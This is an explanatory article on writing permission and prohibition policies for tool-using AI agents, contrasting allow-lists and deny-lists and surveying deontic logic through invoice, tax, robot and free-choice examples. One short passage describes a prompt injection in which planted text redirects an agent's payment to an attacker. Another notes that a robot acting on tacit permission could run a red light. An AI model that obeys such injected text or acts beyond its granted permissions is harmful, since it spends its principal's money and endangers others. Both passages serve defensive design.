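# Specifying what an AI agent may do, compared with specifying what it must not do

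## What permissions and prohibitions do for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can open files, send messages or spend money as well as produce text. Someone has to state which of those actions it may take, by listing permissions ("it may pay these suppliers"), prohibitions ("it must not delete records") or both. Whether the two forms are interchangeable, as they appear to be, is a question for deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The answer matters in practice to anyone who has to write or approve rules for an agent.

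### Agents, requests and policies

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work for human users "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The user gives the task in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The model searches the mail, fetches the messages and writes the file, making a separate tool call for each step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts more weight on independence. It defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals.

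*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool call works. The host program that runs the agent gives the model a definition of each available tool. The model emits a structured call that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. The host executes the call and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next. The paper's definition of a tool call covers reading as well as writing. This matters because an agent that reads an inbox sees private messages, some of which may contain instructions that a stranger planted for the agent to follow.

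A *request* is one proposed action with its details. "Pay supplier 3 a small amount" and "pay supplier 9 a small amount" use the same tool but are different requests, so a rule can treat them differently.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues use the word more broadly, for every party whose authority bears on a call, including the human user, the company that deploys the agent, sub-agents, and the tools themselves. The broader definition is useful because a user may ask for something the company prohibits, and the company may install a tool that a given user has no right to use. The basic questions arise even with a single principal.

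A *policy* is the full set of rules for deciding requests, including a default for requests that no rule mentions and a way to settle conflicts between rules. The *policy engine* is the program, outside the AI model, that applies the policy to each request. In NIST's *Glossary*, the policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and a separate component, the policy enforcement point, carries out the decision. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for agents with a policy engine, the model proposes a tool call. Before the call reaches the tool, the engine checks, among other things, whether the tool is in the catalogue, whether the policy permits the declared intent and whether sensitive arguments came from an acceptable source. If the checks succeed, the agent receives a token, which a gateway verifies before forwarding the call. The engine in *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using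 agents, can return allow, deny or "prompt", which refers the request to a person.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that neither instructions nor training can guarantee that a model follows the rules, because a model trained never to do something refrains only with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context. A check that stops 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find. A model may still follow its instructions most of the time, which is useful, but a principal who wants to know what the agent *can't* do needs a check that does not depend on the model's compliance. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) concludes from the same worry that no part of the policy may come from the model's output, directly or indirectly, even when someone is drafting the rules, because the model would then supply both the action and the fact that is supposed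 to authorise it.

### Being able to and being allowed to

An agent's list of tools is different from its list of permissions, though the two are easily confused. *Agentao* distinguishes between them as registration and authorisation. Registering a tool makes it visible to the model and callable, while authorisation determines whether a particular call may go ahead in the current context.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* shows what goes wrong when a system treats access to a tool as permission for any use of it. An agent with a payment tool is about to pay a merchant's verified account, but text that an attacker has planted in the material it reads changes the account in the proposed call to the attacker's own. A check on the tool's name and the format of its arguments lets the payment through, because the agent is entitled to have the tool and the altered call is correctly formatted.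 Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has real authority but someone else controls how it uses it. The paper's remedy, ScopeGate, authorises each call separately before it takes effect, checking it against verified accounts and spending limits set by the operator.

Knowing who sent a request is not enough to decide whether to allow it. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which determines whether the policy allows the action. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for the action it is attempting.

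The same gap between ability and permission exists for people, but it mostly causes no trouble. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that an employee who is technically able and formally authorised to do something may still hold back because it would be inappropriate or needs a second opinion. Supervision, professional duty and the fear of losing one's job provide much of the restraint that written permissions don't. An agent has no career to protect, and its principal can't assume that it will recognise the exceptional case. Shajari argues this from how organisations work and does not measure it, but it seems right that permissions that are safe for an accounts clerk may be too generous for software doing the clerk's job.

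An agent can have permission to do something it is unable to do, such as pay a supplier when the connection to the bank is down. Similarly, a prohibition marks an action as forbidden, but an enforcement point has to refuse the request to prevent the action.

Least privilege, the usual rule in computer security, allows an agent to do only what its task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their projects, that the work is done. Their policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, and denies it access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Even for this small task, the principal needs both permissions and a prohibition.

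That policy was easy to write because the task was tiny. Booth and colleagues asked the public about a harder case, which is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions might not be fully predictable at deployment. There is no official method yet, but NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the replies and, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still taking comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" on the project's page.)

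### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic provides a compact notation for all this. Let *a* stand for an action and ¬*a* for not doing it. Then:

- O*a* means that the agent must do *a* (obligation).
- F*a* means that the agent must not do *a* (prohibition).
- P*a* means that the agent may do *a* (permission).

The textbook treatment takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it:

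F*a* = O¬*a*

P*a* = ¬O¬*a*

Suppose *a* is "delete record 4". The definition of prohibition makes "the agent must not delete record 4" the same as "the agent is under an obligation to leave record 4 undeleted", and it is hard to see what anyone could object to in that. According to the definition of permission, the agent may delete record 4 exactly when it has no obligation to leave it undeleted. Substitute F*a* for O¬*a* and the definition becomes shorter:

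P*a* = ¬F*a*

To permit an action, on this account, is simply for the action not to be prohibited.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme, or close variants of it, to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century and finds it quite explicit in Leibniz. The entry calls these definitions natural and very widely used, though "not uncontestable".

*Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1956; first published in 1951), the paper that established the subject in its modern form, instead takes permission as the one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted (we may not steal, hence we must not steal), and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. In symbols, O*a* = ¬P¬*a*. The same equation follows from the textbook definition of permission, P*a* = ¬O¬*a*. Replacing *a* with ¬*a* gives P¬*a* = ¬O¬¬*a*, which simplifies to P¬*a* = ¬O*a*, and negating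 both sides gives von Wright's formula. The logic is therefore the same whether one starts with what the agent must do or with what it may do.

"Permitted" has a slightly wider meaning here than it often has in conversation, because it includes obligatory acts. If the principal requires the agent to log every payment, the agent is also permitted to log every payment, since it would be odd to require an act and forbid it at once. Von Wright calls an act indifferent if a person may either do it or not do it, such as smoking in a railway smoking compartment. The encyclopedia calls such an act optional. Every action is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. The encyclopedia shows that this division depends on the assumption that obligations never conflict, ¬(O*a* ∧ O¬*a*), and a policy that several people have edited over several years may well break that assumption.

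Under the textbook definition of permission, P*a* = ¬O¬*a*, an agent is permitted to do anything it has no obligation to refrain from, even if no principal ever considered the action. Many logicians therefore distinguish explicit permission, which some rule states or implies, from weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) treat several notions of permission side by side. The question behind everything that follows is whether the textbook definition is an adequate account of permission for an agent's policy.

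### The invoice assistant

For example, a company (the principal) might use an agent to help with its invoices. The agent has four tools, which let it read any of 20 invoices, email any of 20 addresses, delete any of 10 records, and pay any of 10 suppliers. It can pay each supplier an amount in any of 5 bands, numbered from smallest to largest, so there are 50 possible payments and 100 possible requests in total.

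Each of the 100 requests is a kind of action, so "Pay supplier 3 in band 1" counts as one request even if the assistant makes it every month. Von Wright likewise uses "act" in his logic to mean a kind of action, such as theft, rather than a particular theft.

The company permits all 20 reads. It permits emails to the 10 supplier addresses, numbered 1 to 10, but not to the other 10. It permits payments to suppliers 1 to 8 in the two lowest bands, which is 8 × 2 = 16 requests. It permits no deletions.

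| Action | Possible requests | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Email an address | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay a supplier | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| Delete a record | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 54 |

The most direct way to write this down is an *allow-list*, a list of permitted requests used with *default deny*, the rule that the engine refuses any request that no rule mentions:

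- Allow: read invoices 1–20.
- Allow: email addresses 1–10.
- Allow: pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 1–2.
- Refuse everything else.

The same boundary can also be a *deny-list*, a list of prohibited requests used with *default permit*, under which the engine allows any request that no rule mentions:

- Refuse: email addresses 11–20.
- Refuse: pay suppliers 9–10 in any band.
- Refuse: pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 3–5.
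- Refuse: delete records 1–10.
- Allow everything else.

The refusals cover 10 + 10 + 24 + 10 = 54 requests, as they should.

Suppose the assistant asks to pay supplier 4 in band 2. Both lists permit the payment, since the third line of the allow-list covers it and nothing in the deny-list does. Both block the same payment in band 3, because no line in the allow-list permits it and a line in the deny-list prohibits it. Under either list, the assistant may email supplier 9 but not pay it.

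The agreement does not depend on which cases were chosen. Shajari compares statements of authority by the set of requests that satisfy them, and the same method applies here. Let *R* be the set of 100 requests and *A* the set of 46 that the company permits. Under the allow-list, the engine allows a request *r* exactly when *r* is in *A*. The deny-list contains *D*, the set of requests in *R* that are not in *A*, and under this list the engine allows *r* exactly when *r* is not in *D*. A request in *R* is outside *D* exactly when it is in *A*, so the engine gives the same answer to each of the 100 requests under either list.

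Converting the allow-list into the deny-list used the textbook definition twice. First, the deny-list prohibits the 54 requests that the company did not permit. Second, the other 46 are now permitted only because the deny-list does not prohibit them. For example, the allow-list has a line granting the assistant the right to read invoice 12, whereas under the deny-list, which has no line about invoices, the assistant may read it because no rule forbids it.

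The rewriting lost nothing if P*a* (*a* is permitted) means only ¬O¬*a* (there is no obligation to refrain from *a*). But if a permission is more than the absence of a prohibition, the rewriting removed 46 permissions that the company had given, and something of value may have been lost with them.

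## Deciding which kind of permission is meant

Logicians distinguish several meanings of "may". Whether the company lost anything by turning its allow-list into a deny-list depends on which one it meant.

### Weak and explicit permission

Von Wright's first system had only one kind of permission, but in the 1960s he separated weak permission, the absence of a prohibition, from explicit permission, which he called "strong". An act is explicitly permitted only if the authority that makes the norms has considered it and decided to permit it. An authority can therefore weakly permit an act it has never considered. If the norms don't contradict each other, every explicitly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but the reverse doesn't hold.

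In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Ross disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Ross's view has some merit. If no rule ever forbade the assistant to read invoice 12, a rule permitting it doesn't change what the assistant may do today, so it may seem pointless. But the rule may still matter to people other than the agent, such as an auditor who wants to know who approved an action, or an administrator considering a new prohibition.

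Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish an act that a rule permits from one that no rule mentions. In its usual semantics, an act is obligatory if it happens in every perfect world, where everything is as it should be, and permitted if it happens in at least one. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with an imaginary town whose mayor, Mary, has forbidden dogs and enacted a rule that people may have a cat or not. No rule mentions bobcats. John wants to keep one in his garden and believes that he may, while Mary thinks he should have asked. The logic cannot represent the lack of a rule about bobcats. If no perfect world contains a bobcat, bobcats are forbidden, and if some perfect world does, they are permitted in exactly the same sense as cats.

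Legal logicians usually distinguish explicit from weak permission by asking what the town's code entails. The code entails that cats are permitted, so the permission is explicit. It doesn't entail that bobcats are forbidden, so they are weakly permitted. This works, but "the code entails a permission" is a statement about the code, and a logic whose only permission operator is P*a* = ¬O¬*a* has no formula for it.

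### Indifference and the absence of a ranking

Calegari and colleagues look for the difference in the town's preferences instead. Write *w* ≼ *v* for "situation *v* is at least as good as situation *w*". The town is indifferent between the two if *w* ≼ *v* and *v* ≼ *w* both hold, and the situations are incomparable if neither holds. They compare only situations that are otherwise alike, such as a house with a cat and the same house without one. The town ranks those two equally because it has decided that both are fine, but it has no ranking of a house with a bobcat against the same house without one. Asking only whether either option is better would miss this difference, because the answer is no in both cases.

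The paper represents such preferences in a conditional preference network, which gives each feature of a situation a table ranking its values. The ranking can depend on other features (the town wants a fence if there is a dog and no fence if there isn't). Five yes-or-no features produce 32 possible situations. Because the network has no table for bobcats, a diagram linking these situations by preference splits into two pieces, one with a bobcat and one without. The paper calls situations in different pieces strongly incomparable. Two situations within one piece can also be incomparable, when the town has ranked each feature but not the combination. The existing rankings make this gap easier to repair. A policy author faces the same two gaps when nobody has considered an action or a combination of familiar actions.

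Indifference describes well what lawyers call a liberty, which is permission both to do something and not to do it. It fits the invoice assistant less well, because the company permits the assistant to pay supplier 4 in band 2 but also wants its bills paid. Calegari and colleagues represent only obligations and liberties and assume that any one-sided permission follows from one or the other. An account of explicit permission for an agent should probably not require the principal to be indifferent to the permitted act.

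### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, begin from a different complaint about deontic logic. Logicians apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms as if they were statements, even though norms are neither true nor false. People can obey or disobey "file your tax form", but it makes no sense to call it false.

Input/output logic avoids this by keeping norms out of formulas altogether. A conditional norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), in which *a* is the condition and *x* is the content. A code then consists of two sets of pairs:

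- *G* contains the obligations. If (*a*, *x*) is in *G*, then *x* ought to be so when *a* is.
- *P* contains the stated permissions. If (*a*, *x*) is in *P*, then *x* may be so when *a* is.

To find out which obligations apply in a situation, one runs the facts through *G*. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take the known facts, *A*, and add everything that follows from them logically. Call the result Cn(*A*).
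2. Find every norm in *G* whose condition is in Cn(*A*), and collect the contents of those norms.
3. Add everything that follows logically from these contents.

In symbols, out(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*))). Suppose the only norm in *G* is that employed people must file a tax form, and the facts are that Ana is employed and 30 years old. Since Ana is employed, the output is that she files a tax form, along with whatever follows from that. The output does not include "Ana is employed", because input facts don't automatically become obligations. They shouldn't, since having a job doesn't mean that one ought to have it.

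One stronger version of the operation allows reasoning by cases, and another allows a derived obligation to serve as the condition for a further norm. The simple version is enough for what follows. The notation (*a*, *x*) ∈ out(*G*) means that *x* is obligatory in situation *a*, and (*a*, ¬*x*) ∈ out(*G*) means that *x* is prohibited there.

**Negative permission** is weak permission under another name:

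(*a*, *x*) ∈ negperm(*G*) if and only if (*a*, ¬*x*) ∉ out(*G*)

An action *x* is negatively permitted in situation *a* if the obligations don't prohibit it there. This definition doesn't use *P*, the set of stated permissions, so a code can have many negative permissions even if *P* is empty.

**Static positive permission**, which Makinson and van der Torre call "forward" permission, is explicit permission made precise. They point out that a code must permit more than the items it lists, because some further permissions follow from those, and the difficulty is to say what "follow" means. Their answer is to add one stated permission to the obligations, treat it for the moment as if it were an obligation too, and see what comes out:

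(*a*, *x*) ∈ statperm(*P*, *G*) if and only if (*a*, *x*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ *Q*) for some *Q* ⊆ *P* with at most one member

*Q* may be empty, in which case the output consists of obligations. Whatever is obligatory is therefore statically permitted as well.

**Dynamic positive permission** depends on what would happen if someone changed the code. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) explains the idea in words: an act is dynamically permitted in a given context if prohibiting it there would block the exercise of some static permission. In symbols:

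(*a*, *x*) ∈ dynperm(*P*, *G*) if and only if (*c*, ¬*z*) ∈ out(*G* ∪ {(*a*, ¬*x*)}) for some (*c*, *z*) ∈ statperm(*P*, *G*), where *c* is a situation that could arise

Under this definition, *x* is dynamically permitted in situation *a* if adding a prohibition on *x* in *a* would make the code prohibit something, *z*, that the original code statically permits. In the 2025 paper's example, a code permits people to express themselves freely, and a ban on printing cartoons of Mohammed would also ban free expression. Printing the cartoons is therefore dynamically permitted, although no norm explicitly permits printing.

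Static permission is the kind of permission an agent or policy engine needs to assess an action under the current rules. Dynamic permission is more useful to whoever writes the rules, because it shows which prohibitions they can't add without revoking a permission they have already granted.

### The tax form and the vote

In Makinson and van der Torre's example code, employed people must file a tax form and people aged 18 or over may vote, so *G* = {(employed, file)} and *P* = {(18, vote)}. Five pairs are enough to distinguish the definitions.

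| Situation and act | Obligatory | Static | Dynamic | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, files a tax form | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Aged 18, votes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Employed, votes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Under 18, votes | no | no | no | yes |
| Employed, doesn't file | no | no | no | no |

The norm in *G* obliges an employed person to file a tax form. Filing is also statically permitted, because *Q* may be empty. It is dynamically permitted, because banning employed people from filing would prohibit something statically permitted, and negatively permitted, because nothing prohibits it.

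*Aged 18, votes.* The code currently neither requires nor prohibits voting at 18. If *Q* contains the voting norm, the output for an 18-year-old includes voting, so voting is statically permitted. It is also dynamically permitted, because a ban on voting at 18 would directly contradict that permission.

Being employed does not by itself give a person static permission to vote, because a person can be employed at 17, so employment doesn't trigger the voting norm. But suppose a legislator adds a rule that employed people must not vote. The rule would forbid voting by employed people over 18, whom the code statically permits to vote. Voting by the employed is therefore dynamically permitted.

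The code permits people to vote at 18, but this doesn't prohibit them from voting earlier, and *G* contains nothing about voting. Voting by a child is therefore negatively permitted. It isn't dynamically permitted, because a legislator could prohibit it without taking the vote away from anyone who has been given one.

An employed person has none of the three kinds of permission not to file. The obligation to file prohibits not filing, which rules out negative permission. Adding the voting norm doesn't produce a permission not to file, so there is no static permission. The test for dynamic permission is to add a prohibition on not filing, but the code already contains one, so repeating it removes no existing permission.

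Each column contains every "yes" in the column to its left. Olszewski and colleagues prove part of this in general. If the code is coherent, meaning that no obligation contradicts a static permission, then obligations are always static permissions, and static permissions are always negative ones. Suppose the code also said that prisoners must not vote. A prisoner aged 30 would then be both statically permitted to vote and prohibited from voting, so the static permission would no longer guarantee a negative one. A common repair is to treat one norm as an exception to the other.

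### One permission at a time

The set *Q* in the definition of static permission has at most one member, so two permissions cannot combine. The standard example is Alice, who is allowed to drink and allowed to drive. If *Q* could contain both norms, the output would include drinking and driving, and Alice would be statically permitted to do both together. With only one norm in *Q*, the output can include either drinking or driving, but not both.

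The restriction also has a technical reason. A code may permit people to open a window and also to close it. If both permissions went into the calculation together, the output would be contradictory. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the code would permit everything.

A permission does combine with obligations. An employed person aged 18 is statically permitted both to vote and to file a tax form, because the filing norm is in *G* and only the voting norm has to come from *P*. This makes sense, because a permission would be of little use if it lapsed whenever its holder had a duty.

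Olszewski and colleagues report Jörg Hansen's objection that the restriction is too severe. If Alice may drink and may take a taxi, surely she may do both on the same evening. Hansen proposes letting permissions combine as long as they are consistent with each other. This seems right about the taxi, but logical consistency alone doesn't rule out combining permission to drink with permission to drive, since it is possible to do both. The code must also contain a norm against drink-driving for that combination to be inconsistent with it.

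The invoice assistant has the same problem. The company permits it to pay supplier 3 in band 2 and supplier 4 in band 2. The company may have meant to allow both payments on the same day or only one of them, and the two permissions don't specify which. An engine that checks each request separately will allow both. If the company wants to prevent the combination, it has to write a rule that forbids it.

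Splitting a permission can be as risky as combining two. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of a patient who may take two medicines together, the first of which is safe only with the second. In the logic called simple-minded output, permission to take both implies permission to take the first, because "takes the first" follows from "takes both". They recommend logics without that inference for permissions whose parts belong together. Permission to pay a supplier and send a payment notice may be one of these.

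### Narrower and wider conditions

If the company permits something under one condition, the kind of permission determines whether it still holds when the assistant faces a more specific situation.

A static permission still holds under a narrower condition. If people aged 18 may vote, then employed people aged 18 may vote, because they still meet the norm's condition. It doesn't necessarily hold under a wider condition, because permission to vote at 18 gives no static permission to people in general.

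Negative permission works the opposite way. The tax code requires employed people to file, but being a person isn't enough to trigger that requirement, so people in general have a negative permission not to file. Narrowing the condition from "person" to "employed person" removes the permission. Widening a condition never does, because a prohibition that covered the wider situation would cover the specific one too.

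Dynamic permission follows the same pattern as negative permission. The employed are dynamically permitted to vote, but the employed under 18 are not, because banning that smaller group from voting would not affect anyone who has been granted the vote. A dynamic permission still holds when its condition is widened, because a prohibition with the wider condition blocks everything the narrower one would have blocked.

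These patterns matter for an agent because the engine always decides a specific request. The company's deny-list has no rule against sending email in general, but it does prohibit an email to address 15. Someone who checks a policy and finds no general ban on email has therefore learned very little about whether a particular email is allowed. By contrast, a grant that permits emails to supplier 9 covers one sent on a Sunday or one with an attachment, unless another rule prevents it. This makes a grant dependable, but it also means that a carelessly wide grant covers cases the company never imagined.

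### Later work on the three kinds

Olszewski and colleagues extended the definitions of weak and explicit permission to a family of sixteen input/output logics, half of which have a built-in check that discards inconsistent results. In one of their examples, a person is a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland. Luxembourg obliges its citizens to vote in the European elections, Poland only permits it, and nobody may vote twice. The check prevents the obligation and the permission from combining into voting in both countries.

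For seven of the sixteen logics, the paper proves that a fixed set of rules can derive every explicit permission the definition allows. The proof rearranges derivations so that each premise occurs only once, which matters because a derivation may use only one stated permission. There is no matching result for weak permission. An explicit permission can be derived from a norm, but a weak permission holds because a certain prohibition can't be derived, and it is much harder to characterise what a set of rules fails to produce. If an auditor asks why the engine allowed a payment, the company can produce the rule behind an explicit permission, but for a weak permission it has to show that no combination of rules forbade the payment.

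A stronger logic derives more from the same norms, so it yields more explicit permissions. It also yields more prohibitions, and therefore fewer weak permissions. Olszewski and colleagues leave dynamic permission for future work because the existing methods do not work in logics with the consistency check.

*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) brings a similar distinction into Lennart Åqvist's preference-based logics. These logics rank possible states from better to worse, and an act is permitted under a condition if it occurs in at least one of the best states that meet the condition. The ranking is usually given, but Ciabattoni and colleagues calculate it from a finite list of allowances written by a designer. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other satisfies.

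They distinguish an explicit permission, which is on the list, from an implicit one, which follows from the list. (Both are "explicit permissions" in the wider sense used so far.) They also define a tacit permission as the absence of a prohibition. The list contains only allowances, so prohibitions have to be inferred. An act is prohibited if the list and the known facts yield a permission to refrain from it but not a permission to do it.

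The paper's case study is a robot at a road junction, with two allowances. The robot may cross when the light is green, and it may cross when the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right. The light shows exactly one of red, green and flashing orange, and it is possible to cross when the light is green and the right is clear. From this the paper concludes:

- At a red light, no permission to cross follows.
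- At a green light, the robot may cross.
- At a flashing orange light, with nothing known about traffic from the right, no permission follows.
- When the light isn't red and no vehicle is approaching from the right, the robot may cross.

At a red light, the two allowances about crossing don't imply a permission to cross. On the paper's definitions, they don't imply a prohibition either, because that would require a permission to stay put at red, which they don't provide. Crossing at red is therefore tacitly permitted. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone. A robot that did so could drive through a red light without breaking any rule it had been given.

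In this logic, an explicit allowance still holds under narrower conditions, as a static permission does, if the action is still possible. An implicit permission may not, since the best states overall can be quite different from the best states in which, say, it is raining. Checking whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete in this logic and co-NP-complete in the corresponding logic without the list of allowances, which computer scientists generally believe is easier.

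### A test for a policy author

The word "may" looks the same in all these cases, so an author has to find out what a sentence would mean in the policy at hand. The definitions suggest a procedure:

1. Look for a rule that grants the permission, either alone or together with the policy's obligations. If there is one, the permission is explicit, in the static sense.
2. If there is no such rule, imagine adding a prohibition on exactly what the sentence describes. If it would forbid something that a rule grants, the permission is dynamic.
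3. If it wouldn't, check whether an existing rule already prohibits the action. If none does, the permission is weak. If one does, the sentence is false.

Consider three sentences about the invoice assistant, judged against the grants in the company's allow-list.

The sentence "The assistant may pay supplier 4 in band 2" expresses an explicit permission, because the third line of the list grants it. Under the deny-list, the same sentence would express only a weak permission, because no line there grants any payment.

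Suppose that all ten supplier addresses are outside the company, as are some of the other ten. The sentence "The assistant may email people outside the company" then states a dynamic permission. No line grants outside email in general, but a ban on it would block the emails to suppliers that the second line grants. The sentence is better placed in a note to whoever edits the policy, or in a check, run after every change, that emails to the ten suppliers still go through. The author should not turn it into an "allow" rule, because that would let the assistant email any outside address.

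The statement "The assistant may keep a list of the invoices it has read" expresses a weak permission if no rule prohibits keeping the list, because none of the company's grants covers it and a ban on it would not change any of the 46 permitted requests. A company that wants the assistant to keep such a list should write a rule that permits it, because otherwise the engine's answer will depend on the policy's default.

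## Permitting a choice or a goal without permitting too much

Each permission so far has been for a single act. People also permit choices ("you may pay by card or by transfer") and goals ("you may reconcile the accounts"), and in both cases they can easily permit more than they intend.

A customer told that she may pay by card or by transfer will assume that either method is fine. Von Wright made the point in 1968 with the sentence "you may work or relax", which normally gives the listener permission to work and permission to relax. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, trace what logicians call the free choice problem to this remark.

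Standard deontic logic yields less than the customer assumes. Let *a* stand for paying by card and *b* for paying by transfer. The textbook definition of permission, P*a* = ¬O¬*a*, gives:

P(*a* ∨ *b*) = ¬O¬(*a* ∨ *b*)

= ¬O(¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*)

= ¬(O¬*a* ∧ O¬*b*)

= ¬O¬*a* ∨ ¬O¬*b*

= P*a* ∨ P*b*

The third line holds because an obligation to avoid both methods is the same as an obligation to avoid cards and an obligation to avoid transfers. The last line means that at least one method is permitted, but not which one. In this logic, "the assistant may pay supplier 4 in band 2 or band 3" is true of the invoice assistant simply because the company permits band 2. An assistant that interpreted the sentence as people usually do would treat band 3 as permitted too.

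### How one permission becomes every permission

The obvious remedy is to add the missing inference to the logic as a new principle, the free choice principle:

P(*a* ∨ *b*) → (P*a* ∧ P*b*)

Governatori and Rotolo show in a few lines why this fails. Let *a* be any permitted act and *b* any act at all.

1. *a* → (*a* ∨ *b*). If *a* happens, then *a* or *b* happens.
2. P*a* → P(*a* ∨ *b*). This follows from line 1 by a standard rule: if one thing implies another, permission for the first implies permission for the second.
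3. P(*a* ∨ *b*) → (P*a* ∧ P*b*). This is the free choice principle.
4. P*a* → (P*a* ∧ P*b*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. P*a* → P*b*, from line 4.

Suppose *a* is reading invoice 12 and *b* is deleting record 4. The company permits the reading, so by line 2 it permits the assistant to read invoice 12 or delete record 4, and by line 3 it permits the deletion. The same steps work for any other *b*, which leaves the assistant with no obligations. For example, if *b* is leaving a payment out of the log, P*b* means that the assistant has no obligation to log the payment.

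Line 2 looks odd even without the new principle. In *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, Shi (2024) gives the example of a child who may eat an apple, and so by this rule may "eat an apple or drink alcohol". Ross described the underlying paradox in 1944. In the standard logic the result is harmless, because it means only that at least one of the two is permitted. Adding the free choice principle makes it follow that the child may drink alcohol.

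### Blocking the derivation

Avoiding line 5 requires giving up something that an earlier line depends on. Governatori and Rotolo consider abandoning either classical logic, which line 1 depends on, or the rule behind line 2, and they prefer to give up the rule.

That choice makes sense if the permission is explicit. Here E*a* means "*a* is explicitly permitted", and P*a* still means weak permission. If a policy's only rule permits the assistant to read invoice 12, nobody has granted it permission to "read invoice 12 or delete record 4", so the rule behind line 2 should not hold for E.

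But a separate operator is not enough. Reading invoice 12 is logically equivalent to either reading it and deleting record 4 or reading it and not deleting record 4. If equivalent descriptions are interchangeable, an explicit permission to read the invoice is also an explicit permission for that disjunction, and the free choice principle then yields a permission to read the invoice *and delete the record*. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* reports a similar problem, in which the unrestricted principle produces a permission not to pay a bill that one is obliged to pay, even when the disjunction is obtained without a weakening step like line 2.

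One response is to stop treating equivalent descriptions as interchangeable. Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac do this in a theory that Governatori and Rotolo review, in which an act is permitted if doing it would normally bring no sanction. Governatori and Rotolo object that the theory uses non-equivalent formulas for rules that seem to mean the same thing. For example, in some card games the first player is obliged not to play a trump, which seems the same as being forbidden to play one, but the theory distinguishes the two. A policy with several authors could hardly work like that, because one will write "must not" where another writes "is not permitted to".

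Governatori and Rotolo keep equivalent descriptions interchangeable and restrict free choice instead. Their guarded principle has two parts:

(E(*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ O¬*a*) → E*b*

(E(*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ P*a* ∧ P*b*) → (E*a* ∧ E*b*)

The first part removes a prohibited option from the choice. The second makes each option explicitly permitted once none of those left is prohibited.

Suppose a manager writes that the assistant may pay supplier 4 in band 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and another rule prohibits bands 3 to 5. Applying the first part three times removes the prohibited bands and leaves an explicit permission for "band 1 or band 2". The second part then permits each of these. Governatori and Rotolo remove options one at a time because a single rule that removed some prohibited options and permitted the rest could remove only bands 4 and 5 and declare band 3 permitted. If every band were prohibited, the last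 one left would be both permitted and prohibited, so an authority can't coherently grant a choice while banning all the options.

The guard is useful only if there are two kinds of permission. With only weak permission, "*a* is not prohibited" and "*a* is permitted" mean the same thing, so the guarded principle would reduce to the claim that if *a* and *b* are permitted, then they are permitted.

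The main example is a dinner guest who may eat or talk, but must not talk while eating. Under the unrestricted principle, a guest who starts to eat is both permitted and forbidden to talk, and can avoid the contradiction only by neither eating nor talking. Under the guarded principle, a guest who is eating may eat but may not talk.

Other rules can depend on the individual permissions, which is a reason to keep some form of free choice even though dropping it altogether would be simpler. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a shop that lets online customers whose clothes don't fit either exchange them or keep them and get a refund of 10. A customer who is entitled to an exchange and chooses it must return the item in its original packaging. Without some form of free choice, the logic cannot derive the permission to exchange, so it cannot derive the duty to return the item in its original packaging.

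The guarded principle also has drawbacks. Suppose the company obliges the assistant to "leave record 4 undeleted and log the request". If obligations don't follow the rule behind line 2, this instruction does not imply an obligation to leave record 4 undeleted, so the guard may miss the ban on deleting it. Governatori and Rotolo offer a stronger version that removes any option an obligation rules out by implication.

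A more troubling problem is what the paper calls "controlled" permission explosion. If a rule explicitly permits something trivially true, such as "the assistant may email supplier 9 or not", then every act that isn't prohibited becomes explicitly permitted. This happens because "email or don't email" is equivalent to "delete record 4, or email, or don't email", and the guard lets through each option that no rule forbids. In two of the paper's six logics, which keep the rule behind line 2, any explicit permission has this effect. The paper suggests an axiom that nothing trivially true is explicitly permitted. Without it, a careless "may or may not" would remove the distinction between what the company granted and what it never considered.

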